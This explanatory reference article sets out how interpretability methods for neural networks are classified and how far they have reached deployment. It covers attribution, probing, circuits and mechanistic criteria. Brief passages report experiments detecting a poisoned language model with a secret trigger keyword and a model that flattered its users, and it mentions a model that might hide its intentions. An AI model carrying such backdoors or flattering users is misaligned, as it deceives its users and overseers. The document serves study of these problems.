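# How interpretability methods for deep neural networks are classified, and which have reached deployment

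## Networks, explanations and what counts as deployment

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple numerical units. Its rules are not written by hand; a training procedure uses large numbers of examples to set the strengths of the connections between units. Such networks label photographs, read medical scans and write text, but even their builders usually cannot fully explain how a network produced a particular output. Interpretability research tries to supply these explanations. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. It reviews over 300 works, focusing on methods that examine a network's internal parts. Judging how many of these methods people rely on outside research requires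 some terms, first for describing networks and then for describing use.

### What a network computes

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

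A neuron with inputs 0.5, 2 and 1, weights 0.8, −0.3 and 1.5, and a bias of −0.5 multiplies each input by its weight to get 0.4, −0.6 and 1.5. These products and the bias add up to 0.8, and because the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it. If the third input falls from 1 to 0, the sum becomes −0.7, so the neuron outputs 0. With the other two inputs fixed, the output is positive only when the third input is above about 0.47, so the neuron works as a crude detector for whatever the third input measures.

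A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs but weight them differently. In symbols, it turns a list of numbers *x* into σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is the table of weights, *b* the list of biases and σ the simple function. The next layer takes the result as its input, and a network with many layers is called "deep". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper ones combine these into faces or objects. Edge detectors emerge because they reduce the error, without a programmer specifying them.

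The weights stay fixed once training stops, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input. The 0.8 and the 0 above are activations. An interpretability method can work on either weights or activations, but activations exist only while the network is processing an input.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. Most are transformers, in which every layer has an attention module that moves information between token positions and a block of neurons that then works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both parts add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. An activation in a language model is therefore located by its layer and token position. A model with 50 layers and 5,000 numbers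 per position would produce 250 million residual-stream activations on a text of 1,000 tokens.

### Why visible numbers stay hard to read

Anyone with a network's files can read every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the files contain no description of what those numbers are for. Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

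A natural first step in interpreting a network is to record what each neuron responds to. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough capacity to represent its concepts separately. Interpreting weights is also difficult because many of them may not matter. Räuker and colleagues note that engineers can often delete most of a network's weights with little loss of performance.

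Experiments in November 2026 show how much of the difficulty of interpreting networks comes from training. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of a small network directly and read the weights of other networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) then compared networks written this way with trained ones. The network Astra wrote for the video game Breakout had about 20,000 weights, 96% of them zero. Two language models, working separately, translated it back into ordinary program code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small.

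Astra recovered much less from trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own choosing and gave Astra the raw weights, with no tools. It recovered the layout of the board, including the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game, and named that game correctly in all three runs. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when a separate action whacks the mole. In a game about a falling asteroid, it did not identify that the spaceship below was firing the hazards. The layout is easy to read from these networks, since a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows it to a person, but the rules of the game are harder to recover.

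*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar split with a different reader, Claude Opus 5.5, and image networks of about 125,000 weights. The model's arithmetic was good. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes, it saw that the outputs fell into two groups, which corresponded to vehicles and animals. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups but was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it remembered the usual order. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on CIFAR-10's animal photographs. These are mostly single runs, but they illustrate a problem that affects every method in the field. An explanation can sound right without matching what the network computed, so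 plausibility is not evidence of that match, which researchers call faithfulness.

Trained networks are readable to some extent. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analysing small networks, and let it write programs and run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 478 problems in which a program had constructed the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained networks. It still passed 69% of the hardest group, where the weights came from training and the answer depended on data it could not see. On 30 problems drawn from the tasks on which Astra had done worst, its successor Astra 6.2 solved 29 and Astra solved 13, so these problems are becoming more solvable, at least for small networks.

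Progress has been smaller for language models. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two models of 190 million weights each and told it that someone had poisoned one of them so that a secret keyword would make it produce gibberish. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs, but it never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoned model would do. Running the network can help. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an MIT experiment in which Astra had to spot a language model that habitually flattered its users. Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs of models when it had a tool for inspecting attention.

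### Interpretability, transparency and documentation

Interpretability concerns methods for understanding a network, whereas transparency concerns what other people are able to see. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for AI risk, ties transparency to how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. A company can be transparent in this sense by publishing all of its model's weights, even if the difficulties just described keep anyone from understanding the model. Another company might learn a good deal from its model's activations and tell nobody.

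Developers can make a model more transparent by documenting it. The most common form of documentation is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), it summarises a trained model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a system card as covering the risks of a deployed system and the measures against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

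Neither kind of card is an interpretability method, though developers may use them to report results from such methods. *MetaGAI* cites an analysis of many model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation scattered over white papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts. If a developer's documents do not mention a method, that is weak evidence that the developer does not use it.

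Authors do not consistently distinguish transparency from interpretability. *Toward Transparent AI*, despite its title, is a survey of interpretability methods. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats interpretability as a component of transparency, while *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), on AI in education, equates transparency with a model's inherent interpretability. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "transparency" to mean that the developer discloses the parameters and lets users observe the system's other features. NIST has since changed its view, but in a 2021 draft it linked transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance.

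"Explainability" is also used inconsistently. NIST uses it for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, while *Transparent AI* (2025), a Canadian white paper, reverses the two definitions. Seven of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) called the terms interchangeable. In this reference, "interpretability" covers both.

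### Five stages of use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "deployment" to mean making an AI system available for its intended use, whether inside the company that built it or to customers. An interpretability method and the model it examines can differ in how widely they are used. For example, a company may release a model to millions of people after a single researcher has looked at its activations once.

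This reference therefore uses its own five-stage scale for methods. From the second stage on, a method has become a transparency tool, which here means software or a routine procedure that lets people other than the method's inventors use it.

| Stage of use | Evidence that places a method there |
|---|---|
| Research prototype | A paper describes the method and its inventors' experiments |
| Public tool | A maintained software library lets other people run it |
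| Internal use by the developer | The developer reports applying it to its own models |
| Live use in a product | The company states that it runs in a product |
| Explanation given to the person affected | Someone receives a notice that draws on its output |

An audit before release counts as internal use. It is more than research because it may well influence whether and how the company releases the model, but it ends before the model reaches customers. In live use, the method keeps running while people use the product, for instance by checking the activations behind each request.

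The order of the stages does not rank methods by scientific merit. A lender could send out thousands of notices based on scores that nobody has tested for faithfulness, while careful experiments could support a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. Methods can also skip stages, because a developer can use its own method without a public library. For internal and live use, the only evidence is often the company's own statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know particularly little about the systems that AI companies use only internally, so some internal use probably goes unreported.

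### Why the model matters as well as the method

Suppose a bank has for years explained its credit decisions by scoring how much each input contributed. The bank's model is small and may not be a neural network. It works on tabular data, with one row per applicant and perhaps twenty columns with names like "income" and "missed payments". Applicants can learn something from a score for each column because the columns already mean something to people.

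When the same method is applied to a language model reading a contract of 1,000 tokens, it scores 1,000 fragments of text but does not explain the millions of unnamed activations between those fragments and the answer. Barez and colleagues note that SHAP, a widely used scoring method of this type, identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. That may be enough for the bank, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know whether a language model is hiding its intentions, and the bank's long experience with the method does not help answer that question. Daily use of a technique on small tabular models therefore does not count as deployment on deep networks.

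Results do not automatically carry over between deep networks either. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model's behaviour may fail on another, and that evaluators' findings can stop applying to a model that keeps changing after release. A difference in size alone can stop results from carrying over. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports a test by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457, far fewer than the billions in large language models.

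## How general surveys sort explanation methods

Surveys of explainable AI (XAI) sort methods by how they work, what they explain and what their output looks like, and rarely by who uses them. There are dozens of these taxonomies, and new ones keep appearing. *GFGE* (2026), an attempt to unify the field's methods, cites an "expanded taxonomy" that Elsayed and colleagues published the same year. Most taxonomies reuse a handful of distinctions, or axes.

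### The recurring axes

An intrinsic method makes a model easier to understand through its design or training. The usual example is a short decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A post hoc method explains a model after training, for example by drawing a heatmap over a photograph to mark the pixels that most affected the network's label.

A local explanation covers one output, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) contrast the reasons a lender rejected a particular loan application with the key features that govern galaxy formation.

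Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method only feeds inputs to a model and reads the outputs, so it works on any type of model. LIME, for example, removes randomly chosen words from a text or patches from an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as scores for each word or patch. This kind of scoring, which SHAP also does, is called feature attribution. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internals, and some also need the model to have a particular design. Class activation mapping (CAM), which draws heatmaps for image networks, works only on those that end in a certain kind of averaging layer.

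Methods that are both local and post hoc can still give explanations in different forms. One might give a rejected loan applicant a list of scores, while another gives a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. Other methods produce rules, sentences or similar cases from the training data.

Some surveys also sort methods by intended audience. Langer and colleagues suggest that people affected by a decision will mostly want local explanations, that regulators trying to curb discrimination in general will care less about single cases, and that developers may prefer model-specific methods that show a model's internals. These suggestions are plausible, but the field has little evidence about what each audience needs. Miller and colleagues found that many XAI authors propose what they feel is a good explanation without justifying it.

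*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Speith found only three distinctions common to all of them: intrinsic or post hoc, local or global, and model-specific or model-agnostic. The papers are less consistent in classifying methods by the form of the explanation or by its audience.

### What makes a model transparent

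Many later surveys build on *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which separates transparency, or how a model works, from post hoc explanation, or what else people can learn from the model. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean a property of the model itself, which is narrower than the everyday sense of disclosure, and divides it into three levels.

A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The three-input neuron in the previous section is simulatable. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree holds all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but they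 have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties without the others, which is why Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent, but nobody can simulate it, and it isn't decomposable either if engineers have heavily processed its inputs. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree. Weights can also be misleading even when they are readable. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

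Lipton lists text, visualisations, local explanations and similar examples as common post hoc approaches. They can explain an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, and people explain their own decisions in much the same way. But the explanations may not be faithful to the model. Lipton describes a game-playing system with a second model trained to reproduce human players' explanations. Those explanations might not describe how the system makes its decisions at all. Cynthia Rudin later went further and called for an end to opaque models in high-stakes decisions.

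Later authors kept Lipton's terms but changed some of their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, however, a tiny network could be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent, because nobody can guarantee how its training will go. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies algorithmic transparency to how the finished model produces an output, rather than to how it is trained. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does the same, requiring that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, this requirement would count any deep network with published weights as algorithmically transparent, although Lipton gives deep learning as an example of a method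 that lacks it.

### Sorting the evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main scheme sorts tests of explanations, and it has three categories.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who would use it, as they do the real task or part of it. For example, if a method is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should compare the result with how well human-written explanations help on the same task.

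Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, so researchers can recruit lay people and run larger experiments. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what change to an input would produce a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs a linear model uses. The proxy is informative only if someone has already shown that people better understand models that score well on it. A tree with six branches scores better on size than one with sixty, but it may not help a doctor make better diagnoses.

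Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the test to the claim, so a paper claiming that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors or at least on a closely related task. This is expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers working on language models rarely do it. The same survey uses "functionally-grounded" only for tests of faithfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim's broader sense also includes measures of simplicity, on which a short list of rules could score well while describing the model badly. Readers told that a method "passed functionally-grounded evaluation" therefore still need to find out what the researchers measured.

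### Degrees between local and global

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo et al., 2020) covers only neural networks and sorts methods along three dimensions. The first separates passive methods, which explain a trained network, from active ones, which change its design or training. This is close to the split between post hoc and intrinsic methods. The second dimension is the type of explanation, and the third ranges from local to global.

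The four types of explanation are easiest to see with a network that labels animals:

- A logic rule might state that the network labels an image "fish" because certain features are present and others absent.
- Hidden semantics gives the meaning of an internal part, such as a neuron that responds to animals' heads.
- Attribution scores the pixels, usually as a heatmap.
- Explanation by example might show the training images without which the network's answer would have changed most.

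This dimension separates explanations from the methods that produce them. Earlier surveys mixed the two, listing decision trees, which are explanations, alongside sensitivity analysis, which is a method for producing them.

On the third dimension, Zhang and colleagues add a middle category, semi-local, for explanations that cover a group of similar inputs. Anchors, for example, are if-then rules that almost always give the right prediction for inputs near the one being explained. Attribution is usually local, but it can be global if it scores a concept instead of pixels. One such method measures how sensitive the label "zebra" is to stripes across many images.

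Zhang and colleagues rank logic rules highest in explanatory power, followed by hidden semantics, attribution and examples. The reasons are explicit in a rule, while a person looking at a heatmap still has to work out what the highlighted region means. But the ranking is little help in judging which methods are practical for deep networks. If a network has *n* true-or-false inputs, each can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, so there are 3ⁿ possible conditions to search. The KT algorithm, an early method, uses the signs of the weights to reduce this to 2ⁿ. With 20 inputs, that cuts about 3.5 billion conditions to about a million. With the 784 pixels of a small black-and-white image, there are far too many to search in either case.

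Most methods that extract global rules were developed when networks and datasets were small, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single decision tree could faithfully approximate a modern deep network. Their overview lists only eight active methods but several dozen passive ones. Hidden semantics is one of their four types, but surveys that sort methods by the part of the network they examine divide it much further.

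### Merging more than fifty surveys

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) tries to combine the many existing schemes. Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar for work from 2010 to early 2021, first with combinations of terms such as "explainable AI taxonomy" and then with the broader "XAI" and "XAI survey". For each search they scanned the titles of the first 300 results, read the abstracts of the promising ones and followed references to further surveys. They reviewed over 70 surveys and describe more than 50 in detail, mostly highly cited ones. They left out surveys that compared only a few methods, and very short ones that had few citations or whose content the same authors had covered elsewhere.

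Schwalbe and Finzel then collected the terms these surveys use for the properties of methods and grouped the synonyms. "Portability", "translucency" and "transferability" all refer to how far a method depends on access to the model's internals. They combined "faithfulness", "fidelity", "soundness" and "causality" into one measure. Deciding what counts as a synonym took judgement. For instance, Schwalbe and Finzel note that authors more often use "fidelity" when a simple model stands in for the whole original, but still treat it as equivalent to "faithfulness".

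The merged taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. It starts with the problem, meaning the task and how interpretable the model already is. It then covers the explaining component, including its inputs, outputs, interaction with the user and mathematical constraints, and ends with metrics, which it sorts into Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories. The taxonomy expands the usual split between intrinsic and post hoc to four options by adding models that are only partly interpretable and models that produce an explanation along with each answer. To show that the scheme works, Schwalbe and Finzel sort more than 50 example methods by seven criteria, including the task, whether the method is model-agnostic, whether it is global and the form of its explanations.

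They call the taxonomy complete for the literature they searched, and it is probably the best single glossary of the field up to early 2021. It has not become a standard. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists it alongside a newer proposal by Abusitta and colleagues. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on systems that learn by trial and error, reports no consensus on a taxonomy in that area and introduces its own for more than 250 papers. This may be because the field's boundaries are vague. When *Position* (2026) surveyed papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, it counted a paper as explainability research if the paper claimed to be, because there was no formal definition.

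### When two schemes disagree

Speith found that authors build taxonomies in four ways: by how a method functions, by what kind of result it gives, by independent conceptual dimensions such as local or global, or by a mixture of these. Even authors who use similar categories sometimes put the same method in different ones. The clearest case involves two attribution methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as based on perturbation, which means altering the input, and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that use the network's structure.

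A small function from Zhang and colleagues illustrates this. Its output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, changing either one slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient, or rate of change, is zero, and a method that uses only the gradient would give neither input any credit. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients avoid this problem by comparing the input with a reference input, here one where both values are 0.

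Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*) × average gradient for input *i* between *r* and *x*

Here *x* is the actual input and *r* is the reference. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input scores 0.5.

DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints, the reference and the actual input. A network could compute this function with a single ReLU neuron, as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). From the reference to the actual input, the sum inside the neuron falls from 1 to −1 and the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0, a slope of one half. DeepLIFT uses this slope in place of the gradient as it works backward through the network, and each input again scores 0.5.

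Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each fit both categories. Integrated Gradients uses gradients, but it takes them at a series of altered inputs. DeepLIFT compares two inputs, which resembles perturbation, but it passes its scores back through the network's layers. Anyone who assigns each method to only one category has to decide which part of its procedure matters more.

Zhang and colleagues and Schwalbe and Finzel disagree in a similar way about whether some methods are local:

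| Method | One classification | Another classification |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Perturbation (McDermid and colleagues) | Network structure (Samek and Müller) |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients (McDermid and colleagues) | Perturbation (Samek and Müller) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Semi-local (Zhang and colleagues) | Local only (Schwalbe and Finzel) |
| ProtoPNet | Global (Zhang and colleagues) | Not marked as global (Schwalbe and Finzel) |

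Zhang and colleagues classify layer-wise relevance propagation as semi-local because it explains an image relative to a reference, although its heatmap for a single image makes it look local. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, compares patches of a new image with typical patches it learned in training. It uses the same learned patches for every image, but each explanation is about a single image.

Other disagreements are only about terminology. Authors have classified LIME under "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance", and the first two are names for the same category. Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that has separate dimensions for how a method functions and what it produces, and lets a method have several labels. This would remove most of these conflicts but make the diagram less tidy.

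### What a practitioner can learn from a taxonomy

A hospital that wants heatmaps for a network that classifies scans could reasonably start with Schwalbe and Finzel's overview. The hospital can use it to exclude methods for other tasks and see which of the rest need access to the network's internals. If the hospital has the model's weights, about 18 methods remain. If it bought the model from a company that keeps the weights secret, it can't use most of the heatmap methods. The overview doesn't record whether a method is used in practice or has been tested with users, so the hospital can't tell from it which of the 18 have helped radiologists.

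None of the other schemes described here fills that gap. Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately do not analyze particular uses, although their metrics include the right things to measure, such as whether doctors diagnose better with the system's help. They also describe seven software toolboxes, most of which bundle several explanation methods. A method's inclusion in a toolbox is evidence that it has become a public tool, the second stage of use in this reference, but not that anyone relies on it. Alibi's developers intend their toolbox to be ready for production, but that intention does not show that it is used there.

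Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the table a practitioner would want, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and entries recording how well each method worked on each task. One entry might show how much a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They warned that the table would be expensive because every entry requires an evaluation in a real application. Speith's suggestions would take less work: a searchable database of methods, a series of questions to guide the choice, and perhaps a new dimension for how faithfully a method represents the model. These would make it easier to find a suitable method, but someone would still have to test how well it works on the task.

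Frequent mention in surveys does not establish that a method has been deployed, because survey authors read one another and a method can appear in every survey without being part of any product. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) pooled 30 surveys covering over 100 post hoc algorithms. About 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five of the surveys and 91% in fewer than ten, so researchers keep returning to a small core of methods. The study concentrates on algorithms that at least ten surveys mention.

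*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) started from user studies. It first recorded which explanation methods each study had used, then chose a taxonomy by Ali and colleagues to sort them. Only four of the studies explicitly compared several methods. A hospital choosing among 18 heatmap methods would therefore find few direct comparisons, even though researchers have run user studies in medicine.

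## How surveys sort methods that look inside a network

General surveys tend to put all methods that look inside a network into a single category, such as the "hidden semantics" of Zhang and colleagues. That is too coarse for researchers who specialise in internals, because deleting a neuron to see what the network can no longer do supports different conclusions from training a classifier on a layer's activations. Specialist surveys separate these two methods, but some sort mainly by the part of the network a method examines and others by the kind of evidence it provides.

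### Weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations

Räuker and colleagues survey inner interpretability methods, which explain a network's internal structures. They sort these methods first by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations. A subnetwork is a group of connected neurons within the network, and a representation is the full list of activations that a layer produces for an input. Within each category, they separate intrinsic methods from post hoc ones. They also list hazards, properties of networks that make interpretations unreliable.

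| Part explained | An intrinsic method | A post hoc method | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning that ties weights to particular tasks | Weight masking | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning that adds neurons for new tasks | Network dissection | Polysemantic neurons, frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | Training with sparse weights | Circuits analysis | No separate entry |
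| Representations | Concept bottleneck models | Probing | No separate entry |

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they explain. They argue that how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer with a goal than whether it runs during or after training. An engineer who wants to correct a false fact in a language model, for example, needs to know which weights or neurons to edit. The argument is weaker for someone who receives a finished model. A hospital that buys a trained classifier cannot use intrinsic methods, which run during training, so it would do better to consider timing first.

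Sorting by part also separates related methods, as Räuker and colleagues acknowledge. Continual learning, which trains a network on new tasks without letting it forget old ones, appears under both weights and neurons. Some versions update certain weights more than others for each kind of data, while other versions add neurons for new tasks. In both cases, people can describe a weight or neuron by the task it serves. But the researchers who developed these techniques were trying to prevent forgetting and have paid little attention to interpretation, so this use remains largely undeveloped.

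In weight masking, an algorithm tries to switch off as many of a trained network's weights as possible while the network still performs well on a chosen subset of the data, such as photographs of dogs. The remaining weights are the ones the network needs for the dog photographs. They also form a subnetwork, so weight masking can belong in two rows of the table.

Network dissection describes neurons using a dataset of images in which people have labelled the concepts. It compares where a neuron is active with where a concept appears, and scores the match as the area of overlap divided by the total area that either covers. If a neuron is active on 400 pixels, the label "dog" covers 500, and 300 pixels are in both, the score is 300 / (400 + 500 − 300) = 0.5. Later versions match neurons to logical combinations of labels or write captions for the image patches that activate them. All of these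 methods depend on the dataset, so a neuron that detects something nobody labelled may go unexplained.

Feature synthesis avoids this limit by constructing an input that excites the neuron as strongly as possible. These inputs can look strange, and Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment in which natural images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthesised ones did.

Ablation, or switching a neuron off, gives more direct evidence of what the neuron does. If a neuron detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising dogs without it. This test can fail when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time with at least one of two neurons working and 50% of the time with neither. Switching off either neuron alone doesn't change the accuracy, so both look useless. Shapley values can correct for this by averaging the effect of removing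 a neuron over different combinations of the other neurons being on or off. In this example, removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 0 percentage points if it is removed first and 40 if it is removed second, so each neuron scores 20. Researchers have used these scores to choose which neurons to remove or modify to reduce bias.

Räuker and colleagues call neurons that are unimportant to the network "frivolous", and duplicated neurons are one kind. Engineers can delete some frivolous neurons outright and remove others by rewriting the surrounding weights. Explaining a frivolous neuron may therefore not help explain the network. Polysemantic neurons respond to several concepts, so a description that fits one concept misses the others. Attackers have also exploited polysemantic neurons to fool networks.

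For subnetworks, the intrinsic example is sparsity, since a network with few nonzero weights has fewer connections to trace. However, when researchers deleted weights from networks and applied dissection, they found that the individual neurons had not become clearer. Circuits analysis searches an ordinary trained network for a small group of neurons and weights that performs a specific task. When Räuker and colleagues wrote, many of the method's successes involved toy models and intensive work by experts.

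The representations row is the largest, with seven kinds of method. Concept bottleneck models have a layer trained to output concepts that people chose in advance, while probes test whether a layer's activations contain a particular kind of information. The row also includes ProtoPNet, an image classifier; general surveys disagree about whether it is local or global. Räuker and colleagues classify prototype networks without having to decide between the two. They place them under self-explaining models, which are intrinsic because the explanation comes from the model's own design.

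The intrinsic category also includes adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it. This is meant to make the network robust, but it also makes neurons easier to visualise. "Intrinsic" therefore covers both models designed to be understood and models that became easier to understand as a side effect.

### What later surveys mean by "mechanistic"

After 2022, surveys of internals increasingly used the term "mechanistic interpretability". The term's boundaries are hard to draw, even for a literature search. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found only 23 publications from 2024 in Web of Science when they combined the term with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such searches miss blog and forum posts, as well as papers that use another name for the same work. Searching for "mechanistic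 interpretability" alone also returns unrelated work, since biologists and physicists explain things by their mechanisms too.

The surveys of this period were written for different readers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a review by Bereska and Gavves as a general overview and taxonomy written with AI safety in mind. Rai and colleagues wrote for newcomers who work with language models. Barez and colleagues describe their taxonomy as centred on tasks, meaning what a researcher is trying to find out.

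Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the history of interpretability research as three overlapping lines of work. The first builds models that are interpretable by design, from decision trees to concept bottleneck models. The second grew with large networks and includes SHAP and many heatmap methods, which try to explain why a model made a particular decision. The third, which they call mechanistic, studies how a model solves a general class of problems. The division is loose, since Shapley values appear in the first line, as a companion to simple models, and again in the second as SHAP.

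Within mechanistic work, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept and look for components that correspond to it. By this distinction, a sparse autoencoder belongs to reverse engineering because it finds directions in the activations without being given a list of concepts, whereas a probe is concept-based because somebody has to choose what it will detect.

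The direction matters when a network solves a problem in an unexpected way. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A researcher who had looked for whether it carried digits, as in school arithmetic, would have been testing for the wrong concept.

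Kowalska and Kwaśnicka propose three axes: the component under study, the task, and whether researchers only observe the network or also intervene in it. They class mechanistic interpretability as post hoc and model-specific. This classification fits most of the methods but has no obvious place for transformers trained with sparse weights to make their circuits easier to find. They also count pure observation as mechanistic, unlike the newest of these surveys.

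### Two criteria for mechanistic work

In their survey of methods up to mid-2026, Barez and colleagues sort methods by what they entitle researchers to claim. They count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals, such as activations, neurons or learned weights, and supports causal claims. To support causal claims, researchers must intervene on those internals and establish what the change does.

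SHAP and a linear probe fail different criteria. SHAP performs a kind of intervention by altering inputs and recording what happens to the output, but it describes only the link between the two. A probe reads activations but changes nothing. Gradient heatmaps are harder to classify because computing them requires access to the network's internals. They still fail the first criterion in spirit, since they explain how important pixels are, not how the network represents or uses them from layer to layer.

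Barez and colleagues also set out how to measure a causal claim. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when researchers disable a component:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / normal performance)

Sufficiency is the share that survives when only the component works normally and researchers replace the activations everywhere else with reference values:

sufficiency = performance with only the component / normal performance

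Suppose a model answers 80% of grammar questions correctly. If its accuracy falls to 20% when a certain circuit is disabled, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If its accuracy is 48% when only that circuit works normally, the circuit's sufficiency is 48/80 = 0.6. The model clearly relies on the circuit, but also on something outside it. A third measure, specificity, compares the effect of disabling the circuit on grammar with the effect on other behaviour, because disabling a component that every task needs would also produce a high necessity score.

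A method can score well without explaining the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a behaviour by intervening is much weaker evidence than identifying precisely how the model produces it. An intervention may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

The survey groups methods by the evidence they offer. Behavioural methods, such as benchmarks, record what a model does. Input attribution identifies which inputs mattered. Concept-based methods look for human concepts in the activations or build them into the model, and mechanistic methods study how the internal computation causes the behaviour. The survey's summary table lists these four families and classes probes as concept-based, but the text treats probing as a fifth family with its own section.

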